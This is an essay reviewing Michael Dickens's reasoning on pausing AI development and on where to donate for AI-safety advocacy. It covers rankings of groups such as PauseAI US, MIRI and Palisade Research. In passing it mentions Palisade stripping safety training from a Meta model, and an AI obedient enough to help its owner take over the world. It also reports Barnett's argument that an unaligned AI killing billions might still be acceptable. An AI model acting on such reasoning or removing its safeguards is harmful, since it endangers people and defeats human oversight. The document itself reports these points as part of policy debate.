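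Dickens accepted the point about selected examples and said it had changed his mind "toward greater uncertainty", though he didn't give a new credence. He wasn't persuaded by the point about goodwill. He doubted that alignment would be easy or takeoff slow, and he questioned whether company leaders are open to persuasion. Alexander thought it almost trivial that they are, because companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings about their budgets. Dickens also said he didn't expect pause protests to work, and was choosing "whichever bad plan seems the least bad".

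So they mostly disagree about what goodwill can achieve. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's 20% promise, which was the kind of commitment Alexander hopes for and which, by most accounts, the company didn't keep.

Dickens has since argued against waiting to pause AI development. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (July 2026), he wrote that a developer always has to weigh what it would certainly lose by stopping against an uncertain chance of disaster. He doesn't expect companies under that much pressure to judge the risk rationally, however close to the danger they are.

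In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports a global pause, but if none comes, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to use whatever lead they have for alignment research at the last possible moment. He therefore opposes the view that these companies must stop now, and their staff resign, whatever their rivals do. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop first, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. This would keep much of Alexander's backup plan and test whether rivals are willing to stop, but the company would lose some of the lead that the plan depends on.

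### A pause or a responsible scaling policy

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's commitment to add safeguards or stop if its models reach specified danger levels. Dickens wrote a long critique of RSPs but cut it because their main supporters didn't seem to him to like them much either. These supporters would generally prefer a full pause but think it isn't feasible. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, says in *We're not ready* that the world would pause now if it were up to him, and that even decades might not be enough time to prepare. He is less sure that a partial pause would be good.

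In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development when necessary. An RSP needs both, since a company has to notice that its model is dangerous and then stop. An unconditional pause doesn't depend on the evaluation, which matters if the company doing the evaluating profits from continuing. Dickens would be more optimistic about an RSP that a government enforced.

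The most common objection to a pause is that China, or a less careful company, would carry on. Dickens considers this the best argument for racing but is 90% confident that it is wrong. China was behind and seemed less interested in a race, and treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. He also thinks it matters who builds superintelligence first only if the AI is controllable and willing to help its makers take over the world. He reasons that if alignment is hard, everyone dies whoever wins, and that a fully aligned AI would refuse to help with a takeover.

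Companies want products that follow instructions, and obedience may be easier to train than good values. If so, an AI that does whatever its owner wants is fairly likely, and it matters a great deal who the owner is. Lifland takes this possibility more seriously and still favours an immediate pause. He would use the pause to negotiate with China. He would resume development only if negotiation failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

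Another objection to a pause is hardware overhang. If chips keep improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Dickens answers that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their development. He also argues that avoiding the jump helps only if the more capable models built in the meantime lead to real progress on alignment, which he doubts. He cites a report by the research group AI Impacts that looked for overhangs in other industries and found none that behaved as people expect this one to. Dickens doubts that Altman is sincere in using the overhang argument, because Altman also wants to fund more chip production. An RSP would also create an overhang if it ever made a company stop, so the objection is not a reason to prefer an RSP to a pause.

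Dickens is 85% confident that slowing down is right overall, but only about 80% confident in each of his answers to the five main arguments for speed. If the five were independent, he would have only a one-in-three chance of being right about all of them. He could still be right overall if some of his answers were wrong. A mistake about overhang, for example, would only make a pause less attractive, though he would switch sides if he were wrong about how much would be lost by delaying.

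### What a delay costs

Some people want AI soon because the universe is expanding and every year puts more of it out of reach. Dickens works out how much a delay would lose. Suppose the reachable region stays usable for another billion years and its volume grows with the cube of the time available. After a delay of 100 years, the fraction left is

(1 − 100 / 1,000,000,000)³ ≈ 99.99997%.

The loss from a century's delay is about 0.00003%. Even if the risk of extinction were only 0.001%, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than 3% of that risk. Colbourn cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On Dickens's assumptions, the justified delay would be about 3.3 million years.

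The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI to people alive today. Advanced AI might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them, and if it were delayed by 100 years, the cures would come too late for almost all of them. Dickens replies that this favours speed only for someone whose P(doom) is below about 0.1%, or who gives very little weight to future generations.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter, argued for speed without relying on either condition. His argument assumes that unaligned AIs would be conscious and could have good lives, and that it doesn't matter morally whether the future belongs to humans or digital minds. If AI arrives soon, it might kill billions of people and then build a flourishing civilisation of its own. If it arrives decades later, billions will have died of old age, and humanity will build a similar civilisation. The long-run future is equally good in both cases,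 so a utilitarian has no strong reason to wait.

Dickens called this argument better than any of the arguments for speed he had considered. But he thinks a misaligned AI is much more likely to produce a world with no conscious experience, or with experiences that are neutral or randomly good and bad. Animals evolved to feel happiness because it was useful, but AIs did not evolve, so an AI that took over to pursue some other goal would have no particular reason to make itself happy. Barnett replied that reinforcement learning resembles the way animals learn, and that AIs, like people, will probably have mixed goals, including some about their own experiences. He also asked how likely humans are to create a utopia. Dickens admitted that he hadn't examined his position closely because it is the standard one among AI safety advocates.

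Barnett's argument works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. Dickens gives a 30% chance of extinction from AI. If a 100-year delay would remove that risk, and the AI civilisation were even 1% less valuable than the human one, the expected loss from going ahead would be 0.3% of the future's value, about 10,000 times the loss from the delay. The deaths of people now alive would hardly affect a comparison on that scale. But if the AI civilisation were 1% better, the same arithmetic would favour going ahead. The disagreement is therefore about whether unaligned AIs would have good lives, and neither Barnett nor Dickens had much evidence on that question.

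### Ending a pause

In 2024 Dickens mainly worried that a pause might last too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers that risk low because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes a pause with no fixed length, which would end only when there is a good enough consensus on how to align AIs of any power level.

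Dickens's worry has since reversed. In a September 2026 post on Philosophical Multicore, he revised what he calls a "simplified mental model" from a few months earlier, in which the danger was that developers would race ahead. He now expects a pause to end before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely, so getting one is no longer enough. That makes Alexander's question about a plan for using the pause much more important. PauseAI's condition is an answer in principle, but governments would have to keep to it for years while companies pressed them to let development resume, and experts might agree on a solution that doesn't work.

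A pause that will probably fail can still be worth having. In 2024 Dickens put the chance that AI causes extinction at 75% if humanity doesn't "get its act together". If a pause had a 60% chance of ending too early and leaving that risk in place, and a 40% chance of lasting long enough to remove it, the overall risk would fall to 45%.

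## Choosing the organisations and dividing $40,000

Dickens relied on his own reviews because no grantmaker quite suited him. Most grantmakers in AI safety focus on technical research, and half of the people one programme had selected to give away its money were current or former employees of AI companies. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had up-to-date recommendations on AI policy, but Dickens found them only after doing a lot of his own research, and three of the seven recommended groups were his three least favourite.

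### One or two hours each

Dickens reviewed 28 groups and spent an hour or two on each. He relied mostly on public material and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to give. This saved time, but it makes the reviews hard to compare, since a group near the bottom may have one problem or many. Which groups he reviewed also depended partly on chance. He says he would be more likely to give to AI Impacts, whose report on hardware overhang he cites, than to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, but of the two he reviewed only METR, because he had already put some thought into it.

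Dickens didn't send the groups drafts to check, because that would have taken a lot more work and he had a vague sense that talking to people he was criticising would make him too polite. The post contained two mistakes that an email to the group concerned would have caught. Dickens had ranked MIRI fifth partly because he believed it aimed its new advocacy at the general public rather than policy-makers. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, commented within hours that he had just spent a week in Washington, mostly meeting policy-makers, and that a new team at MIRI was writing for them. Dickens corrected the post the next day and thought better of MIRI, but kept it fifth because work aimed at policy-makers was only part of what it did. He also described the Centre for the Governance of AI as doing mostly alignment research, when most of its research is about policy.

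Dickens disclosed that he had friends at METR and at Palisade Research, one of his favourites, and acquaintances at several other groups. He learned that he had a friend at METR only after reviewing the organisation. He thought he might have ranked Palisade third instead of fourth if he hadn't been trying to resist his bias in its favour.

Dickens ended up with five top candidates, two good groups that didn't need money, nine he would fund if he had more to give, seven he might, and five he wouldn't fund at all. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that this ranking was negatively correlated with his own, which was largely based on the views of people he trusts, but that some of Dickens's criticisms seemed true and important. Readers gave the post a score of 181, and Ariel Simnegar called it "a model example of reasoning transparency". Several of the people who valued that transparency disagreed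 with Dickens's conclusions.

### The five favourites

| Rank | Group | Its work in late 2024 | Planned gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Testing which messages about x-risk persuade people | $5,000 |
| 2 | PauseAI US | Protests and lobbying for a pause | $30,000 |
| 3 | Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress and drafting legislation | none |
| 4 | Palisade Research | Showing policy-makers what AI can do in an attack | none |
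| 5 | MIRI | Arguing for a shutdown of frontier AI development | none |

The other $5,000 was for PauseAI Global, a separate organisation that supports volunteers and was not in the top five.

Dickens looked for organisations that tried to persuade policy-makers, cared more about x-risk than about lesser harms from AI, worked on US policy, and needed money. Only PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and Palisade met all four criteria. The x-risk criterion ruled out most of the policy groups on his list. Control AI and the Existential Risk Observatory were excluded because they don't focus on the United States. The Center for AI Safety had drafted the original version of SB 1047, but it already had about $10 million from two large funders, and the Future of Life Institute had a $400 million endowment.

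The group he ranked first, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, didn't meet all four. As far as Dickens knew, it consisted only of Mikhail Samin, who planned to buy advertisements and measure which explanations of x-risk worked best. Dickens thought the project was cheap and the results could improve everyone else's advocacy. He also liked Samin's track record and his plans for using the results, though Samin had shared those plans privately, so readers couldn't judge them. Dickens expected the fund to drop down his list quickly if it received more money.

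Most of the money went to PauseAI US because so few others would pay for protests. Dickens used to be sceptical of protests, and suspected that people go to them because it's fun and feels like contributing. The evidence he found for them was a bit stronger than he expected. Some of it comes from natural experiments with rain, which keeps people away from a protest but has no obvious connection to their politics. If opinion later differs between wet and dry places, the protest is the likely reason. Several studies of different movements found the protesters' views slightly more popular where it had stayed dry. Dickens doesn't much trust sociology, which he thinks has about the worst replication record of any field. He later reviewed the five strongest studies on protest outcomes and came out in favour of peaceful protest, as he recalled in Philosophical Multicore in November 2025.

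However, most voters already tell pollsters they favour a slowdown, so a lack of popularity isn't quite the problem for a pause campaign. A study of whether protesters' views became more popular gives little evidence about whether anyone will act on them. PauseAI US also organised letter-writing to Congress and had one lobbyist, Felix De Simone, who was fairly junior but getting a good number of meetings with congressional offices.

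Dickens liked that the Center for AI Policy proposed something specific. Its model bill would have made buyers of $30,000 AI chips fill in a one-page registration form, required permits for the most advanced systems, and let the government shut down an AI that was going rogue. He slightly preferred the center to Palisade because the center's staff knew politics better and because he expected institutional funders to find its message harder to accept.

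Palisade had shown that it could remove the safety training from one of Meta's language models. Dickens thought demonstrations like this might be of limited use, since nobody can demonstrate an AI capable of causing extinction until it is too late. But Palisade planned to put more of its effort into persuading policy-makers, and he thought new money would mostly fund that work. MIRI had changed direction more sharply, from technical research to advocacy, and had few results yet. It was working on a website, an online reference and a book. None of these seemed an obviously good idea to Dickens, and he was relying on his high opinion of MIRI's leaders.

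### Judging a group by its reports

Dickens was hardest on groups that try to gain influence in government first and use it later. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government offices and think tanks. He looked at six of their highlighted accomplishments that seemed relevant to AI, and judged three perhaps marginally useful against x-risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful, including an article arguing that people shouldn't worry about x-risk. He concluded with only 55% credence that the world would be better off without Horizon. Six items are a small sample of what fellows do, and a fellow's most useful work in a government office may never appear under their name. Samin was unsure about Horizon too, but had given it $2,500 that year because it might put people who care in places where they matter.

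The Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did badly for a different reason. Dickens skimmed a few of its reports and read two closely. The better one recommended that AI companies have risk specialists who challenge the business's plans but don't make the final decisions, whereas Dickens wanted those specialists to have a veto. The main proposals in the other, a response to a British government consultation, included reducing inefficiency and giving regulators enough expertise. He considered these empty because nobody is in favour of inefficiency. He was 75% confident that the reports weren't good, and argued that if a group's public work is poor, donors have no reason to trust it with private work.

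Stein-Perlman agreed that the publications on AI were "not super impressive" but thought the center did most of its good in private policy work. This is a serious problem for a method that relies on an hour or two of reading public documents. A think tank that wants officials to keep taking its calls has a reason to publish bland reports, so the reports may reveal very little about what it tells them in private. Dickens had considered this possibility and disliked it too, because he thinks hiding one's real concerns is dishonest and works less well than saying what should be done. That is a reasonable objection to the strategy, but it doesn't help a donor judge whether the private work is any good.

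Dickens put METR among the organisations he might fund if he had a lot more money. Its tests could reduce x-risk directly if companies gave it access to their models and stopped development when it found something dangerous. He thought companies often wouldn't give it access and probably wouldn't stop, since they would interpret any ambiguous result in whichever way let them continue. The tests might also give regulators a template for safety rules. He found that more promising, but he wants regulation before anyone has worked out a solid way to evaluate models. Someone who prefers responsible scaling policies to a pause would have good reason to rank METR much higher.

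### Open Philanthropy's funding as a bad sign

Dickens had a rule of thumb not to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. He was 80% confident that its judgment on AI policy was bad, because it preferred respectable groups that played down existential risk, and it wouldn't support groups that worked against AI companies. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, found this rule bizarre, because a funder can have poor judgment without being so reliably wrong that its support counts against a group. He would have been more sympathetic to the argument that work Open Philanthropy funds is less neglected.

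Dickens replied that he was looking for groups that put x-risk first and were willing to oppose companies. He said that if a funder avoids such groups, a grant from it is weak to moderate evidence that the recipient isn't one. He added that the rule hadn't really affected his decision, because he had looked at what the groups were doing. Nanda still disagreed with some of the premises but accepted that the position was reasonable given them.

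Alex Lawsen commented that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade that he had investigated himself. The grant is a counterexample to the rule that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund a policy group focused on x-risk. It also supports Dickens's decision to rank the Center for AI Policy above Palisade, because Palisade was evidently better able to attract a big funder.

### A disputed protest

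Samin, whose own fund Dickens had ranked first, told him not to give to PauseAI US. Samin thought its work was probably doing net harm, and cited a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to Samin, OpenAI was collaborating with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, only on open-source cybersecurity tools, and was in talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Most of the protesters had come because of existential risk, he said, and those he talked to felt misled when they learned this. He also objected to a claim once made on PauseAI's website that people would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and cause society to collapse. PauseAI Global edited the claim after he raised it.

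Samin had an obvious interest, but he didn't ask for the money. He suggested PauseAI Global over PauseAI US, told other readers to give to neither, and considered MIRI the best default. He also said that his own fund had received only a preliminary grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another x-risk funder, and that this should lower people's opinion of his work.

Dickens had read about the protest a few weeks earlier. He agreed that its message was misleading and expected somewhat less of PauseAI US as a result, but didn't change his ranking. Intentional deception would have been close to a dealbreaker, but he didn't think this was intentional. A pattern would also have worried him more than one mistake. Greg Colbourn argued that advocates had too little time left to be so critical of the few people doing anything. Samin answered that he wasn't recommending inaction, and that manipulative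 campaigning would backfire.

Dickens is right that one mistake is weak evidence about a group's honesty, but this one matters more for his argument than he allows. He prefers PauseAI to respectable think tanks largely because it says openly that it fears extinction, yet it had apparently brought people who feared extinction to a protest about military contracts. PauseAI's small budget doesn't answer this objection, because neglectedness makes a donation more valuable only if the work does good. If Samin was right about the harm, more money would have made it worse.

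### Where the money went

The usual advice to small donors is to give everything to their favourite charity, because a small gift doesn't change which charity most needs the next dollar. Dickens agrees and used to do this, but in 2024 he gave the group he ranked first an eighth of the money, because he didn't want to provide too much of the group's small budget. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI Global partly by accident, before he decided to write the post, when he thought the two PauseAI groups were a single organisation. Had he known, he would have chosen the American one, because most of the big AI companies have their headquarters in the United States.

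*Thoughts on My Donation Process* describes choosing the total with few firm rules. It considers whether to spend more from a donor-advised fund, an account for money that the donor has already committed to charity. Higher future earnings and having given little in recent years would both be reasons to spend more now. These considerations didn't determine a specific amount, and the final total was what "felt reasonable".

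Manifund, a site where people post projects and ask for donations, lists $5,000 each from Dickens to Samin's project, PauseAI volunteers and PauseAI US, along with some small earlier gifts. The three $5,000 donations account for $15,000 of the $40,000. The other $25,000 planned for PauseAI US isn't listed, but it wouldn't be if he paid the group directly. Dickens wrote on the site that giving through it was "kind of a pain" and that he did so because applicants provide useful information when they answer its questions. He made the listed donation to PauseAI US after publishing the post, so Samin's objection had not entirely deterred him.

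Dickens recommended the Center for AI Policy but did not donate to it. He wrote on Manifund that his budget was too limited and urged foundations to support it. His $40,000 would have covered about nine days of the $1.6 million the center wanted to spend in 2025. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it had failed to get funding from traditional donors and would have to shut down within 30 days without more money. Dickens had been right that institutions would be reluctant. A donor with his budget could do little alone, which is a reason to prefer very small groups, where $5,000 makes a visible difference.

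Samin's fund didn't get the large grant that would have moved it down the list. In December 2024 he reported that two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had evaluated his fund positively but, as he understood it, they had allocated less than the preliminary grant he already had. A third recommender feared that his fund might swamp effective altruism with people unfamiliar with its ideas. Colbourn thought this was completely the wrong worry, because political pressure requires huge numbers of ordinary people. Dickens agreed that a popular movement could go in directions its founders didn't want, but said that lobbying behind closed doors had already done so.

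MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. It reached far more people than most policy reports do, though nobody has shown that it changed any laws.

### Later writeups and the question of timing

In November 2025 Dickens did another round of shallow reviews, following a longer report on AI policy and advocacy that September. That year's decision took him 200 hours. At the rate he gives, the 28 reviews in 2024 would have taken 28 to 56 hours, not counting the work on causes and strategy. If he could have earned and donated $50 an hour instead, the 200 hours of research cost $10,000, and on a budget of $40,000 it would have had to make his gifts 25% more effective to make up for that. Publishing the reviews makes the time easier to justify, because they can also guide other donors. *Where I Am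 Donating in 2026*, which he sent to readers of Philosophical Multicore on 17 November 2026, begins by saying that he didn't want to spend 200 hours on the decision again.

Three weeks earlier he had written there about whether to give to AI safety now or later, a subject he had been trying to model for eight years. Waiting lets money grow and gives a donor time to see which groups do well, but the money may arrive too late. Suppose donations become worthless once AI outperforms top experts. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of that happening before 2028 at 35–65%. A donor who held on to money until the end of 2027 would then need a return of at least 54% to break even at the lower figure, and 186% at the higher. Someone who expects AI to reach that level around 2050 has much less reason to hurry.

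Groups also need time to turn money into results. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) writes that more funding would be useful within weeks, not months, and that grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety given its urgency and potential. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, and the groups wrote most of their own descriptions for the post, so it is closer to an appeal than an independent review. But it suggests that the funding gap that led Dickens to PauseAI US in 2024 remained in 2026.
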